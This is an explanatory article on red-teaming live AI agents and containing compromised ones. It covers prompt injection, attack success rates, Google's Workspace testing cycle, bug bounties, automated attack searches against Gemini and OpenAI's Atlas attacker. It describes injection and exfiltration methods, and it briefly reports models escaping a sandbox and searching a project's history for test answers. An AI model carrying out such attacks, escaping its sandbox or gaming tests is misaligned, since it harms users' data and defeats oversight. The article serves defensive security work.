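# Continuous Adversarial Testing of Live AI Systems and the Containment of Compromised Agents

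## Agents, attacks on them and the damage a compromised agent can do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can send messages, change records and run programs. Companies use agents to answer mail, write software and process invoices, and the agents need access to company systems to do this. Agents also read text written by strangers, and someone who controls part of that text can sometimes redirect an agent. Training has so far made this harder but has not prevented it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models, reports an academic consensus that better training alone will not fully remove the weakness.

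Companies have developed two practices in response. In continuous adversarial testing, a company attacks its own running systems on a schedule and after each relevant change, then fixes the weaknesses it finds. In containment, a company designs the deployment to limit the damage a compromised agent can do. An agent is compromised when it acts against the intent of its user or the company that operates it, whatever the cause.

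### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine on which they run. The harness opens the mailbox and reads and sends messages.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model then either requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or writes a final answer to the user, which ends the loop. The harness executes each requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and all of their output goes into the same prompt as the instructions.

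Tools need credentials, the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity. A valid credential doesn't show that an action is part of the agent's task. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment system would accept the vendor and the amount, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the task of signing contracts.

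Consider now a support assistant at an online retailer. The retailer's support staff are its users. It reads customers' mail, looks up their records and sends replies, and in its simplest design it can reach the following:

- the shared support mailbox, with older threads and attachments;
- the customer database, through a credential that opens any customer's record (name, address, orders, notes on past complaints);
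- any e-mail address in the world, through a tool that sends mail in the retailer's name without a person's approval.

Anyone can write to a support address, so its mailbox is full of untrusted content, meaning text that someone outside the trusted parties could have written.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in an agent's input to redirect it. The name dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary field of a web page and the database runs them. Developers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat whatever the field contains as data.

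*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection cannot be fixed in the way SQL injection can. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV asking for approval, the model receives both requests as the same kind of text.

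Developers label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, each item has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in descending order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. These labels help, but models do not reliably follow them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it. Greater general capability does not solve the problem either, since Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack.

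David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In classical computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he doubts they can repair a language model in the same way and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. He bases this view on how present models work and presents it as a strong possibility rather than a proven fact.

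An injection is direct when the instructions come from the user and indirect when they arrive in content that the agent retrieves. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), identifies the attacker in a direct injection as the end user, and in an indirect one as the owner or supplier of the content. For example, a customer who types instructions into a support chatbot is attempting a direct injection, but if the customer sends them to a mailbox that an assistant will later read, the injection is indirect.

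The user who enters a direct injection may not know that it is malicious. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test of this kind. In February of that year, an internal tester tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine work but contained hidden instructions to steal data. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent had access to the credentials file, and no egress control (a rule, enforced outside the model, on where data may go) blocked the transfer.

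The obvious danger for the support assistant is an indirect attack. Suppose an attacker emails a complaint about a late parcel and includes a passage asking the assistant for another customer's details. An employee tells the assistant to work through the morning's mail. The harness fetches the message and appends it to the prompt. The model cannot reliably tell that the passage carries no authority, and it requests the other customer's record. The database accepts the credential and returns the record, which the harness adds to the prompt. The model then requests a reply containing the record, and the harness sends it to the attacker.

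The design had no rule restricting each look-up to the records of the customer who wrote in, and no check on what data a reply contained, so the attacker needed neither a stolen password nor a bug in the database. The retailer may not notice such a theft because, as Anthropic observes, the log shows only a successful and authorised call.

Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a mid-2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's widely used Copilot assistant. A crafted e-mail could cause Copilot to send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

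### Three sources of compromise

An agent can act against its user or operator even without an outside attacker. Anthropic sorts the risks by source into external attackers, misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model. Misuse can be malicious or careless. An employee of the retailer might have the assistant pull up a neighbour's orders, or might run a bulk reply without understanding what it does. Misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox (an execution environment that restricts what an agent can reach) to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Shi and colleagues' definition of security also allows for the model itself to be the adversary.

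Defences that judge text or intent have to treat these sources separately. A classifier that detects instructions at odds with the user's wishes may catch an injected email. It had little to detect in the phishing exercise, where the instructions came from the user, and it is not designed to detect a model taking a forbidden shortcut to a legitimate goal. A boundary around the agent restricts its actions whatever the motive. If a credential never enters the environment where the agent runs, an attacker, a careless employee or the model itself cannot take it from there.

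That is why one containment design can protect against all three. But a boundary allows whatever the job requires, so an employee entitled to read customers' records can misuse them without crossing it. The retailer would still need access logs and ordinary staff discipline.

### Measuring attacks and measuring damage

The usual measure of an agent's resistance is the attack success rate: the share of attack attempts, or of scenarios after a stated number of attempts, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Shi and colleagues give it an exact form for data theft. Let *u* be the user's request, *d* the private data and *a* the attacker's text, so that the model *M* produces the output *y* = *M*(*u*, *d*, *a*). A scoring function *A* equals 1 if *y* contains the tool call that the attacker wanted, correctly formed and with the private data in it, and 0 otherwise. Over *N* test conversations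 the rate is the average score:

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *A*(*y*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

The attacker does not know *d* in advance, so a text must work across many different conversations and secrets to score well. In their baseline tests, Shi and colleagues took the best text from each attack method and reported its rate on 500 conversations not used to develop it.

Anthropic reports that, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, because small chances accumulate over repeated tries. Developers also count differently, so rates from two laboratories are rarely comparable.

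The kind of attack matters at least as much. A fixed attack is a text written beforehand that testers use unchanged against every defence. An attacker revises an adaptive attack in response to the defence it faces. Suppose the retailer installs a filter that blocks a well-known injection phrase. The filter will do very well against a fixed list that contains the phrase, but an attacker who sees an email fail will reword it. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that performed well on their fixed test set failed against slightly altered attacks. They note that much research on language models still relies on fixed sets because adaptive attacks are costly and complicated to produce.

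None of these rates measures how much damage a successful attack would do. OpenAI defines three further terms for that. An agent's reachable surface is the systems and data it can access, what it can do with them and where it can send things. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have acted. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

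In the simplest design of the support assistant, all three are large. The reachable surface includes every customer record and e-mail address, no control reduces the harm, and the assistant can complete a leak without anyone else's approval. Suppose the retailer now requires an employee to approve each reply. The maximum completed effect shrinks to reading a record and writing a draft, but the reachable surface stays the same. The effective blast radius shrinks only partly, because a tired employee may approve a bad draft. Discussing a nearly identical agent, OpenAI adds that approval neither undoes the reading of sensitive data nor closes other permitted paths by which the data could leave. It advises limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send.

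Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment in the same way, into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In its experience, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and gain more access. Testing and repair mainly make failures less likely, while containment mainly limits the damage they can do.

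### Where the two practices came from, and four positions

Red teaming, the authorised attack on one's own side to find its weaknesses, is older than language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a table-top war game of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union in the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, and according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) the US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s. The National Security Agency (NSA) brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI developers have since narrowed it to hunting for flaws in models and neglected the systems around them. Their criticism applies to agents, since the leak from the support assistant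 depended on a database credential and a mail tool as much as on the model.

"Assume breach" is the design rule that some component will eventually be compromised, so the others must limit the damage. Debora Plunkett, who headed the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, gave an early public statement of the idea in December 2010. She told a security forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. Rash (2010) wrote in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that this was hardly new, since good layered security had always allowed for breaches. Carr (2012) records in *Assumption of Breach* that the idea had a name in government circles by 2012. A related approach is zero-trust architecture, which checks every request, even one from inside the network. OpenAI lists zero trust among the frameworks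 that security specialists are now extending to agents.

People who build and defend agents take four positions on where security should come from. The first is testing and repair, which assumes that a company that constantly attacks its own live systems will find and fix weaknesses before outsiders can exploit them much. The second is isolation and limited authority, which assumes that some attack will succeed and so relies on enforced limits to what the agent can reach and do. The third is separation, which means that text from strangers should have no power over consequential actions. David C passes on this principle as the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote what it is reading. The fourth is supervision, which relies on a person or a monitoring system to watch what the agent does and stop harmful actions in time.

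Almost no one holds only one of these views. Shi and colleagues want defences at every layer, from the model down to the hardware, Anthropic wants defences that overlap, and OpenAI holds that no single layer of control can establish that an action is safe. They disagree about which layer to rely on most. Shi and colleagues consider training against attacks necessary but not sufficient. David C would put more of the effort into safeguards that contain no language model, and Anthropic's engineers have put most of their effort into containment.

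## The case for testing and repairing live systems all the time

People who would rely mainly on testing and repair point out that a deployed agent keeps changing. Model suppliers release new versions every few weeks or months, developers connect new tools, administrators widen permissions, and attackers copy methods that worked elsewhere. The results of a test at launch are soon out of date. If a company tests once a quarter, a weakness introduced between tests waits six or seven weeks on average for the next one. Continuous testing shortens both that wait and the time from discovery to repair.

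The known ways in which AI agents fail can change a lot in a year. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products, published a list of these failures based largely on interviews and forecasts. After twelve months of attacking deployed agents, the team added seven categories, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Some of the forecasts had held up, others had proved wrong, and testers had found failures that nobody had anticipated. The new categories include agents that operate a computer through its screen and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. A test plan based on the first list would have had no dedicated section for either, yet attackers can hide on-screen instructions in text too small for a person to read, and the public register of software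 flaws gained 99 entries for MCP software in 2025 alone.

A company has advantages over outsiders in finding weaknesses in its own agents. Its testers can read the agent's instructions and logs, try a feature before release, switch off one defence to examine another, and make thousands of attempts without losing their accounts. An injection that works against one agent will often work against another with minor changes, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), so one finding can lead to repairs in several products.

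Companies that prefer to rely on isolation need tests too, because someone can misconfigure a boundary. OpenAI advises security teams to follow a simulated attack to the affected system and confirm there that the boundary limited the outcome.

### The cycle at Google Workspace

In April 2026, Google published a detailed account of such a programme for Workspace, its office software suite, which includes Gmail and Docs. The Gemini models built into Workspace can read a user's mail and files. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company looks for injections there and repairs what it finds.

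Google learns of new attacks from four sources. A human red team simulates attacks based on realistic user profiles and works with the product teams on repairs. Automated red-teaming software generates attack texts and revises them over many rounds, which covers far more cases than people could. (OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar automated attacker for the company's browser agent.) Google pays outside researchers for reporting their findings and invites some of them to live events where they attack features before release. Staff follow public reports of attacks in blogs, press releases and social media, and try those attacks on Google's products.

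Google's security teams then reproduce each finding, check whether they already have it, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner responsible for the repair. All findings go into one catalogue. Reproducing a finding takes more work than with ordinary software because a language model can respond differently to the same input, so testers have to repeat the attack and record how often it succeeds. Under a reward programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, a report that an outsider's text can hijack an agent counts only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold reduces the workload but excludes attacks that could still do harm. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten e-mails has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

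Sorting the submissions is a lot of work. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Of those cases, the centre classed 28% as not a vulnerability and could not reproduce another 4.5%. Language models have added to the work by making long reports easy to write. In 2026 Google changed its bug bounty rules to favour short reports that contain little more than a working demonstration of the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

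Once an attack is in the catalogue, Google uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of it. A variant might keep the attacker's goal but change the wording, or hide the text in a different kind of document. Engineers split the variants into a training set, used to train the defences, and a validation set, held back for testing. Because both sets come from the same catalogued attacks, a good result on the validation set is weak evidence that the defences would stop a new kind of attack. The people and software that search for attacks have to find the new kinds.

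Google then updates its defences, some much faster than others. The quickest updates are changes to settings in a central Policy Engine. It governs the deterministic defences, which apply fixed rules and give the same answer every time. These rules determine when the user must confirm an action, which web addresses the system removes from a response, and which tools the agent may use in sequence. To counter an urgent threat, staff can add a rule to the existing Policy Engine, such as a text pattern that matches and blocks the attack.

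Retraining takes longer than adding a rule because it involves more steps. To retrain a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into harmful and harmless), engineers need enough variants of the attack to train on, a training run, a test on the held-back examples and a check that ordinary mail still gets through. Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions, and changing the main model can affect everything else it does. A new rule changes one condition in one place, and staff can withdraw it if it blocks legitimate work. But a reworded attack can get past a rule, so Google uses rules as "point fixes" and relies on the trained defences to cover the wider family of attacks. Some other defences are language models that follow written instructions. Engineers improve these by rewriting the instructions and measuring the result.

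The last step is to find out whether the repair worked. Google simulates the attacks against several Workspace applications, using a standard set of test material, once with the new defence on and once with it off. The effect of the defence is the difference between the two attack success rates:

effect = ASR(defence off) − ASR(defence on)

If 40 of 100 simulated attacks succeed without a filter and 10 succeed with it, the filter has lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points. The result depends on which other defences are running. If two filters catch the same 30 attacks, switching off only one doesn't change the success rate, and a team could wrongly conclude that it needs neither. A sound comparison also includes runs with both switched off.

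Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making the model less efficient at routine work, and that the new workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%. The account includes no attack success rates or repair times, so outsiders can see how Google's cycle works but cannot judge how well it works.

### When to test, and how to keep old findings closed

Companies combine scheduled tests with tests triggered by specific events. A weekly or monthly run can catch changes that nobody reported, such as a supplier adjusting its own service. A triggered run starts sooner and can focus on what changed.

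OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. Some of these changes are easy to miss. A routine update may let a connector alter a company's records when it could previously only read them, and OpenAI advises keeping the new function blocked until its owner has reviewed it. Testers should also examine tools in combination. The leak from the support assistant needed both its database access and its mail tool, and each might have passed a review on its own.

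A new model is another reason to test again, because a defence tested with one model may behave differently with the next. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) closed a programme that rewarded people for defeating its safety filters and moved the participants to a new one, which tested the filters on the newly released Claude Opus 4. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a bounty for a single model into a standing private programme that covers GPT-5.6 and its successors. Both programmes concern jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules, but agents need repeated testing for the same reason.

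A published attack should also trigger a test run, since attackers can read about it too. After any incident, the response team needs to reproduce what happened and then test the repair against variants of the original attack.

A repaired fault can return if a developer removes a rule without knowing why it was there, or if a new model is vulnerable to an attack that the old one resisted. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which automatically check for old faults. RAMPART, the framework that Microsoft released in May 2026, applies this method to agents. An engineer describes a scenario in code, such as a support ticket that contains an injection. The framework runs the scenario against the agent, then checks which tools the agent called and what changed. The tests can run every time a developer changes the code, and a developer who adds a tool can add its safety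 test in the same change. Microsoft wants the engineers who build the agent to write these tests and to treat a failure like any other bug.

One successful run proves little when a model's behaviour varies, so RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs, such as the 80% in Microsoft's example. That threshold would be far too lenient for a test that checks whether an agent leaks customer data, since the agent could pass even if one attack in five succeeded. If an agent still leaks in 1% of runs after a repair, the chance that it passes *n* independent runs without a leak is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 82% for 20 runs and falls to about 5% only at 300. Small batches are practical to run on every code change, but confirming a serious repair requires a much larger one.

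### Testing a service that people are using

Some weaknesses appear only when the whole system is running. Microsoft's red team warns that tests of the model alone will not reveal attacks that unfold over a long session, or attacks in which one agent deceives another about its permissions. A replica may also differ from the live service in its access rights, its filters or the employees who approve actions.

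Many tests are too dangerous to run on the live service. A test that could delete records, spend money or write to strangers belongs in a replica, which runs the same model, harness and rules on invented data. Tests that compare results with a defence on and off also belong there, because switching it off on the live service would leave real users unprotected. Large automated runs should use a replica too, since thousands of attempts could slow the live service for everyone else. Companies can do most of their attacking in a replica, then repeat a few harmless attacks on the live service to check that it behaves the same way.

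Testers on a live service usually work from dedicated accounts so that the company can tell their activity from a real attack. Anthropic requires outside researchers in its bounty programme to register with a special e-mail address and mark their traffic with an identifying header. It gives participants in its jailbreak programme access to a separate model alias. Testers also commonly plant decoy data, such as an invented customer with a unique name. If that name turns up in an outgoing message, they have proof of a leak without exposing anyone's private information. Rate limits cap the number of attempts in a given period, which protects the service and stops a faulty test script from running out of control.

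Someone must also be able to stop the test, because a test can itself become an incident. OpenAI reports that when an evaluation of its models at the UK AI Security Institute reached beyond its intended limits, the institute stopped it and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. In its guide, OpenAI asks companies to write down, for each agent in production, who responds to an incident, how they stop unsafe work and what must happen before work resumes. It also recommends drills, including one in which the agent tries to send out sensitive data.

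### What human testers and reward programmes find

Human testers are good at combining weaknesses that look harmless one at a time. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and acts for its user. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, OpenAI's engineers at first thought the software flaws involved were useless to an attacker because other safeguards blocked their use. CAISI's researchers combined the flaws with an injection and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

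The same product shows why testing has to continue after launch. VentureBeat reports that before the release, 16 specialists in OpenAI's outside testing network attempted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. Engineers fixed the flaws found in this testing. Yet in early August 2025, the security company Aurascape (2025) reported another flaw, in the temporary machines the agent runs on. Aurascape says OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks.

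Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. The weakness it exploited most consistently was human approval. Testers wore people down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. In some systems the model itself decided when to ask for approval, and testers manipulated that decision. In several engagements, testers used an outside message to achieve a serious result, such as data theft, without anyone clicking on anything after the agent had started. Many of the most damaging attacks began when the agent disclosed details of its tools and rules, often simply because a tester asked.

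NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of similar work by the company's red team. The testers often told an agent that they were administrators or were debugging it, and the agent regularly complied. The agents they could exploit typically had the same four flaws, whatever software the developers had used: unauthorised people could reach the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted its outgoing network connections, and it could read passwords and keys in plain text. All four flaws are in the deployment around the model. The red teaming led to tighter access and isolation, and NVIDIA recommends fixed controls outside the model as the first line of defence.

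An in-house team also lacks some kinds of knowledge. Microsoft's group says it cannot cover every language, region and specialist field, and in July 2026 the company announced gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents for independent research (*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

Reward programmes, often called bug bounties, pay people outside the company to report flaws. Google (2025) received over 150 reports in the first year of its AI bounties, paid more than $55,000 for them, and found that one in six led to an important improvement. The sums have since grown. In April 2025 Google held its first live hacking event devoted to AI, in Tokyo, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the company's AI-related rewards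 for the whole year at $890,000.

Google's dedicated AI programme now bases rewards on the harm an attack causes. It offers up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data, but it does not cover prompt injections or jailbreaks as such, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*. OpenAI raised the maximum reward in its general security programme from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*. Actual payments can be much smaller. Aonan Guan showed that coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub (a Microsoft company) could be hijacked into giving up keys and other secrets. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft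 paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. None of the three published a warning, so people running older versions did not learn of the risk.

These accounts leave out the figures that would best show whether the cycle works. None gives a typical time from report to repair. The two known repair times, one business day and two weeks, come from announcements about successful cooperation, and slow repairs are less likely to be announced. The companies also do not say what share of findings they have repaired, how many repaired weaknesses came back, how often a real attacker found a weakness first, or what the work costs. Microsoft's taxonomy update describes how often attacks occurred only in words such as "very high frequency". Supporters of continuous testing can therefore show that it finds serious weaknesses that earlier tests missed, but published data do not yet show how much it lowers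 the rate of successful attacks on live agents.

### One month at the retailer

The support assistant from the previous section illustrates the whole cycle. The figures are invented. On 1 June the retailer's developers give the assistant a tool that reads delivery notes, the short messages that recipients and couriers attach to a parcel. The new tool triggers a test run on a replica with only invented customers. The next day a tester asks for another customer's address in a delivery note, and the assistant mails it to her. She repeats the attack in 20 fresh sessions, and it works in 11. The catalogue already lists a similar leak through the text of an e-mail, but the retailer's injection filter scans e-mails and not delivery notes, so she files a new entry and assigns it to the team that maintains the parcel tool.

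On 3 June that team adds a rule to the harness requiring an employee to approve any reply the assistant writes after reading a delivery note. In the replica, all 20 repeats of the attack now end with an unsent draft. The team applies the rule to the live service the same afternoon and checks it with one attempt from a test account, aimed at a decoy customer. The rule adds work for employees, who now have to read about 200 parcel replies a day.

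Over the next two weeks, engineers extend the filter to delivery notes. They generate 600 variants of the attack, retrain the filter on 400 and hold back 200 for testing. On 18 June they run those 200 attacks in the replica, with the approval rule switched off so that it doesn't affect the results. Without the filter, 90 of the attacks succeed, compared with 8 when it is on. The filter also blocks 5 of 500 harmless notes, which the retailer considers acceptable.

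Most of the 8 remaining attacks are in languages that the training set barely covered, so the engineers add examples and retrain. Because they have now studied the 200 held-back attacks, they generate 200 new ones for the next test. On 24 June, one of these succeeds. The team keeps human approval for replies that contain an address or an order number, which leaves about 30 replies a day to read. With the filter and the narrower rule on, the team runs the original attack and its variants 300 times, and no private data leaves without approval.

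The team adds the attack to the regression tests, which run on every code change. On 29 June the model supplier releases a new version, and the retailer runs the tests in the replica before switching to it. The delivery-note attack still fails, and the team marks the entry as repaired.

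## Automated attackers and what they found in Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas

The retailer's tester found the delivery-note leak by trying an idea and watching what the assistant did. Software can do this thousands of times. An automated attacker writes a candidate injection, runs it against the target, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. Google's Workspace programme relies partly on such software. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but manual testing could not keep up because the model behaved differently from run to run and developers replaced it so often.

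### What the attacker tries to maximise

An automated search needs an exact goal. The Gemini team built its goal on the attack success rate defined earlier, in which a judge *A* gives 1 if the output of the model *M* contains the attacker's tool call with the private data *d* in it, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the text *a* with the highest chance of success across all the private data and user requests *u* that it might meet:

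*â* = argmaxₐ E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *a*), *d*)]

Here *â* is the best possible text, and argmaxₐ means "the *a* that maximizes the following quantity". E is the average over all requests and data, weighted by how often they occur. Because *A* is either 0 or 1, this average is the probability that the attack succeeds.

Nobody can calculate this directly, since the real requests and secrets are unknown. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues therefore made up 2,000 conversations, each with its own history and secret, and set some aside for testing. The search minimises *L* = 1 − ASR, the share of the *N* training conversations in which the attack fails.

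If a text steals the secret in 30 of 40 conversations, *L* is 0.25. Each step of the search uses a fresh random batch of 25 to 50 conversations, so that the text does not depend on the details of a few. The user's request was the same in every conversation in a scenario, so the experiments measure how well an attack works with new secrets and histories, but not with new requests.

A pass-or-fail score gives the search little guidance. The model often prepared the right e-mail but left a placeholder where the secret belonged, and the researchers could not tell whether such a near miss was a promising start. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can instead use −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of a successful attack in conversation *i*, which falls gradually as the harmful call becomes more likely. But the probability-based scores that the team tried poorly predicted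 whether an attack would work.

The team built four search methods:

- **Actor-critic.** One language model writes a candidate text, the target returns a probability of success, and another model suggests improvements.
- **Beam search.** The software adds random tokens to the end of a plain request and keeps them if they raise the probability of success. It develops several candidates at once and drops the weakest.
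- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).** A model writes several variants of a text, discards the weak ones and branches out from the rest. It sees only what the target writes, and ranks near misses by how closely the output matches the desired tool call.
- **Linear generation.** A model rewrites successful attacks to fit new situations. It can produce many thousands of them, which the team used mainly as training data.

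### Gemini with and without defences

The researchers first attacked Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences against injection and without the guardrails that surround the public product. They varied the secret (a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token), the tool (e-mail or calendar) and the format of the retrieved text, giving twelve settings. In every setting, at least one of the first three methods found a text that stole the secret in more than 70% of test conversations. TAP did best in ten of the twelve and never needed more than 5,000 queries to find its best text. Its worst result was 12.4%, in a setting where beam search reached 86.4%, so testing with TAP alone would have badly underestimated the danger there. The researchers estimate that creating a highly successful text costs under $10.

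They then added eight defences, one at a time, in the setting where the attacker steals a passport number through the calendar. They reused texts developed against the undefended model as fixed attacks, and ran the search again with each defence switched on to produce adaptive attacks. The table gives the highest attack success rate among the three methods.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
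|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Describes and illustrates injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text and tells the model to distrust it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
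| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has taken place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Checks whether the response obeys the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Checks whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The success rate rose for six of the eight defences when the search could adapt. Some individual changes were much larger than the table shows. For example, the actor-critic method's success rate against spotlighting rose from 18% with fixed texts to 82% with adaptive ones.

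The adaptive search did worse against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can make the score too noisy to guide the search without making the model any less vulnerable. A real attacker can use whichever text works, so the higher figure in each row matters. Only the warning and the user-instruction classifier kept that figure below 15%.

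A warning against revealing private data also hinders users who want to send such data to someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also think the warning and the classifiers are probably unusually well suited to these tests, because every attack tried to trigger a single extra tool call. An attack that chained several calls might get past them.

### Training Gemini on the attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations involving many tools, then used their search methods to produce injections that worked in them. To get examples of what the model should have done instead, they ran it again with the warning in place, kept the responses in which the attack failed, and used the user-instruction classifier to remove any that still followed the injection. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the results and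 added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They included the e-mail tool in the training data but left out the calendar tool to see whether the resistance would carry over to it.

They then ran new adaptive attacks against Gemini 2.5 without any other defence. The secret was again a passport number.

| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
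|---|---|---|
| E-mail, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| E-mail, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| E-mail, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Training almost eliminated attacks that depend on strings of random tokens, but it was much less effective against attacks in ordinary language, and TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the unfamiliar tool. Even these results may overstate the benefit of training, because the team used the same search methods to create the training data and to test the trained model.

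Shi and colleagues also tried 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had worked 92% of the time on the old model but only 18% of the time on the new one. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had relied on this easier test alone.

Training worked better in combination with another defence. With the warning added, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool dropped from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already lowered the rate to 10.8% on the untrained Gemini 2.0, so in this setting a short instruction did far more than the training. However, the training did little to reduce the model's usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard at its launch, although some earlier research had suggested that adversarial training always makes a model worse at ordinary tasks.

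The team had run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models' general ability improved greatly, but their resistance to injection did not improve as much, and some versions were easier to attack than their predecessors, so more capable models are not necessarily more secure. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability may be why attacks in ordinary language still worked so often on it.

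A weak model can also look safer than it is because it fails to carry out the attacker's task. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, saw signs of this in two small open models. Gemma 3 resisted attacks better than Qwen3 but completed fewer ordinary tasks. GPT-5 was far more capable than both and resisted attacks much better, so a more capable model isn't necessarily less secure.

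### The attacker that OpenAI built for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model looks at web pages, clicks and types as the user would, and can work in accounts where the user is logged in. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had trained to find prompt injections that work against this agent.

OpenAI's attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI chose this method because an attack on a browser agent may take many steps, and reinforcement learning can work even when only the end of the run shows whether the attack succeeded. The method also lets OpenAI improve the attacker by using more computing power or starting from a better model.

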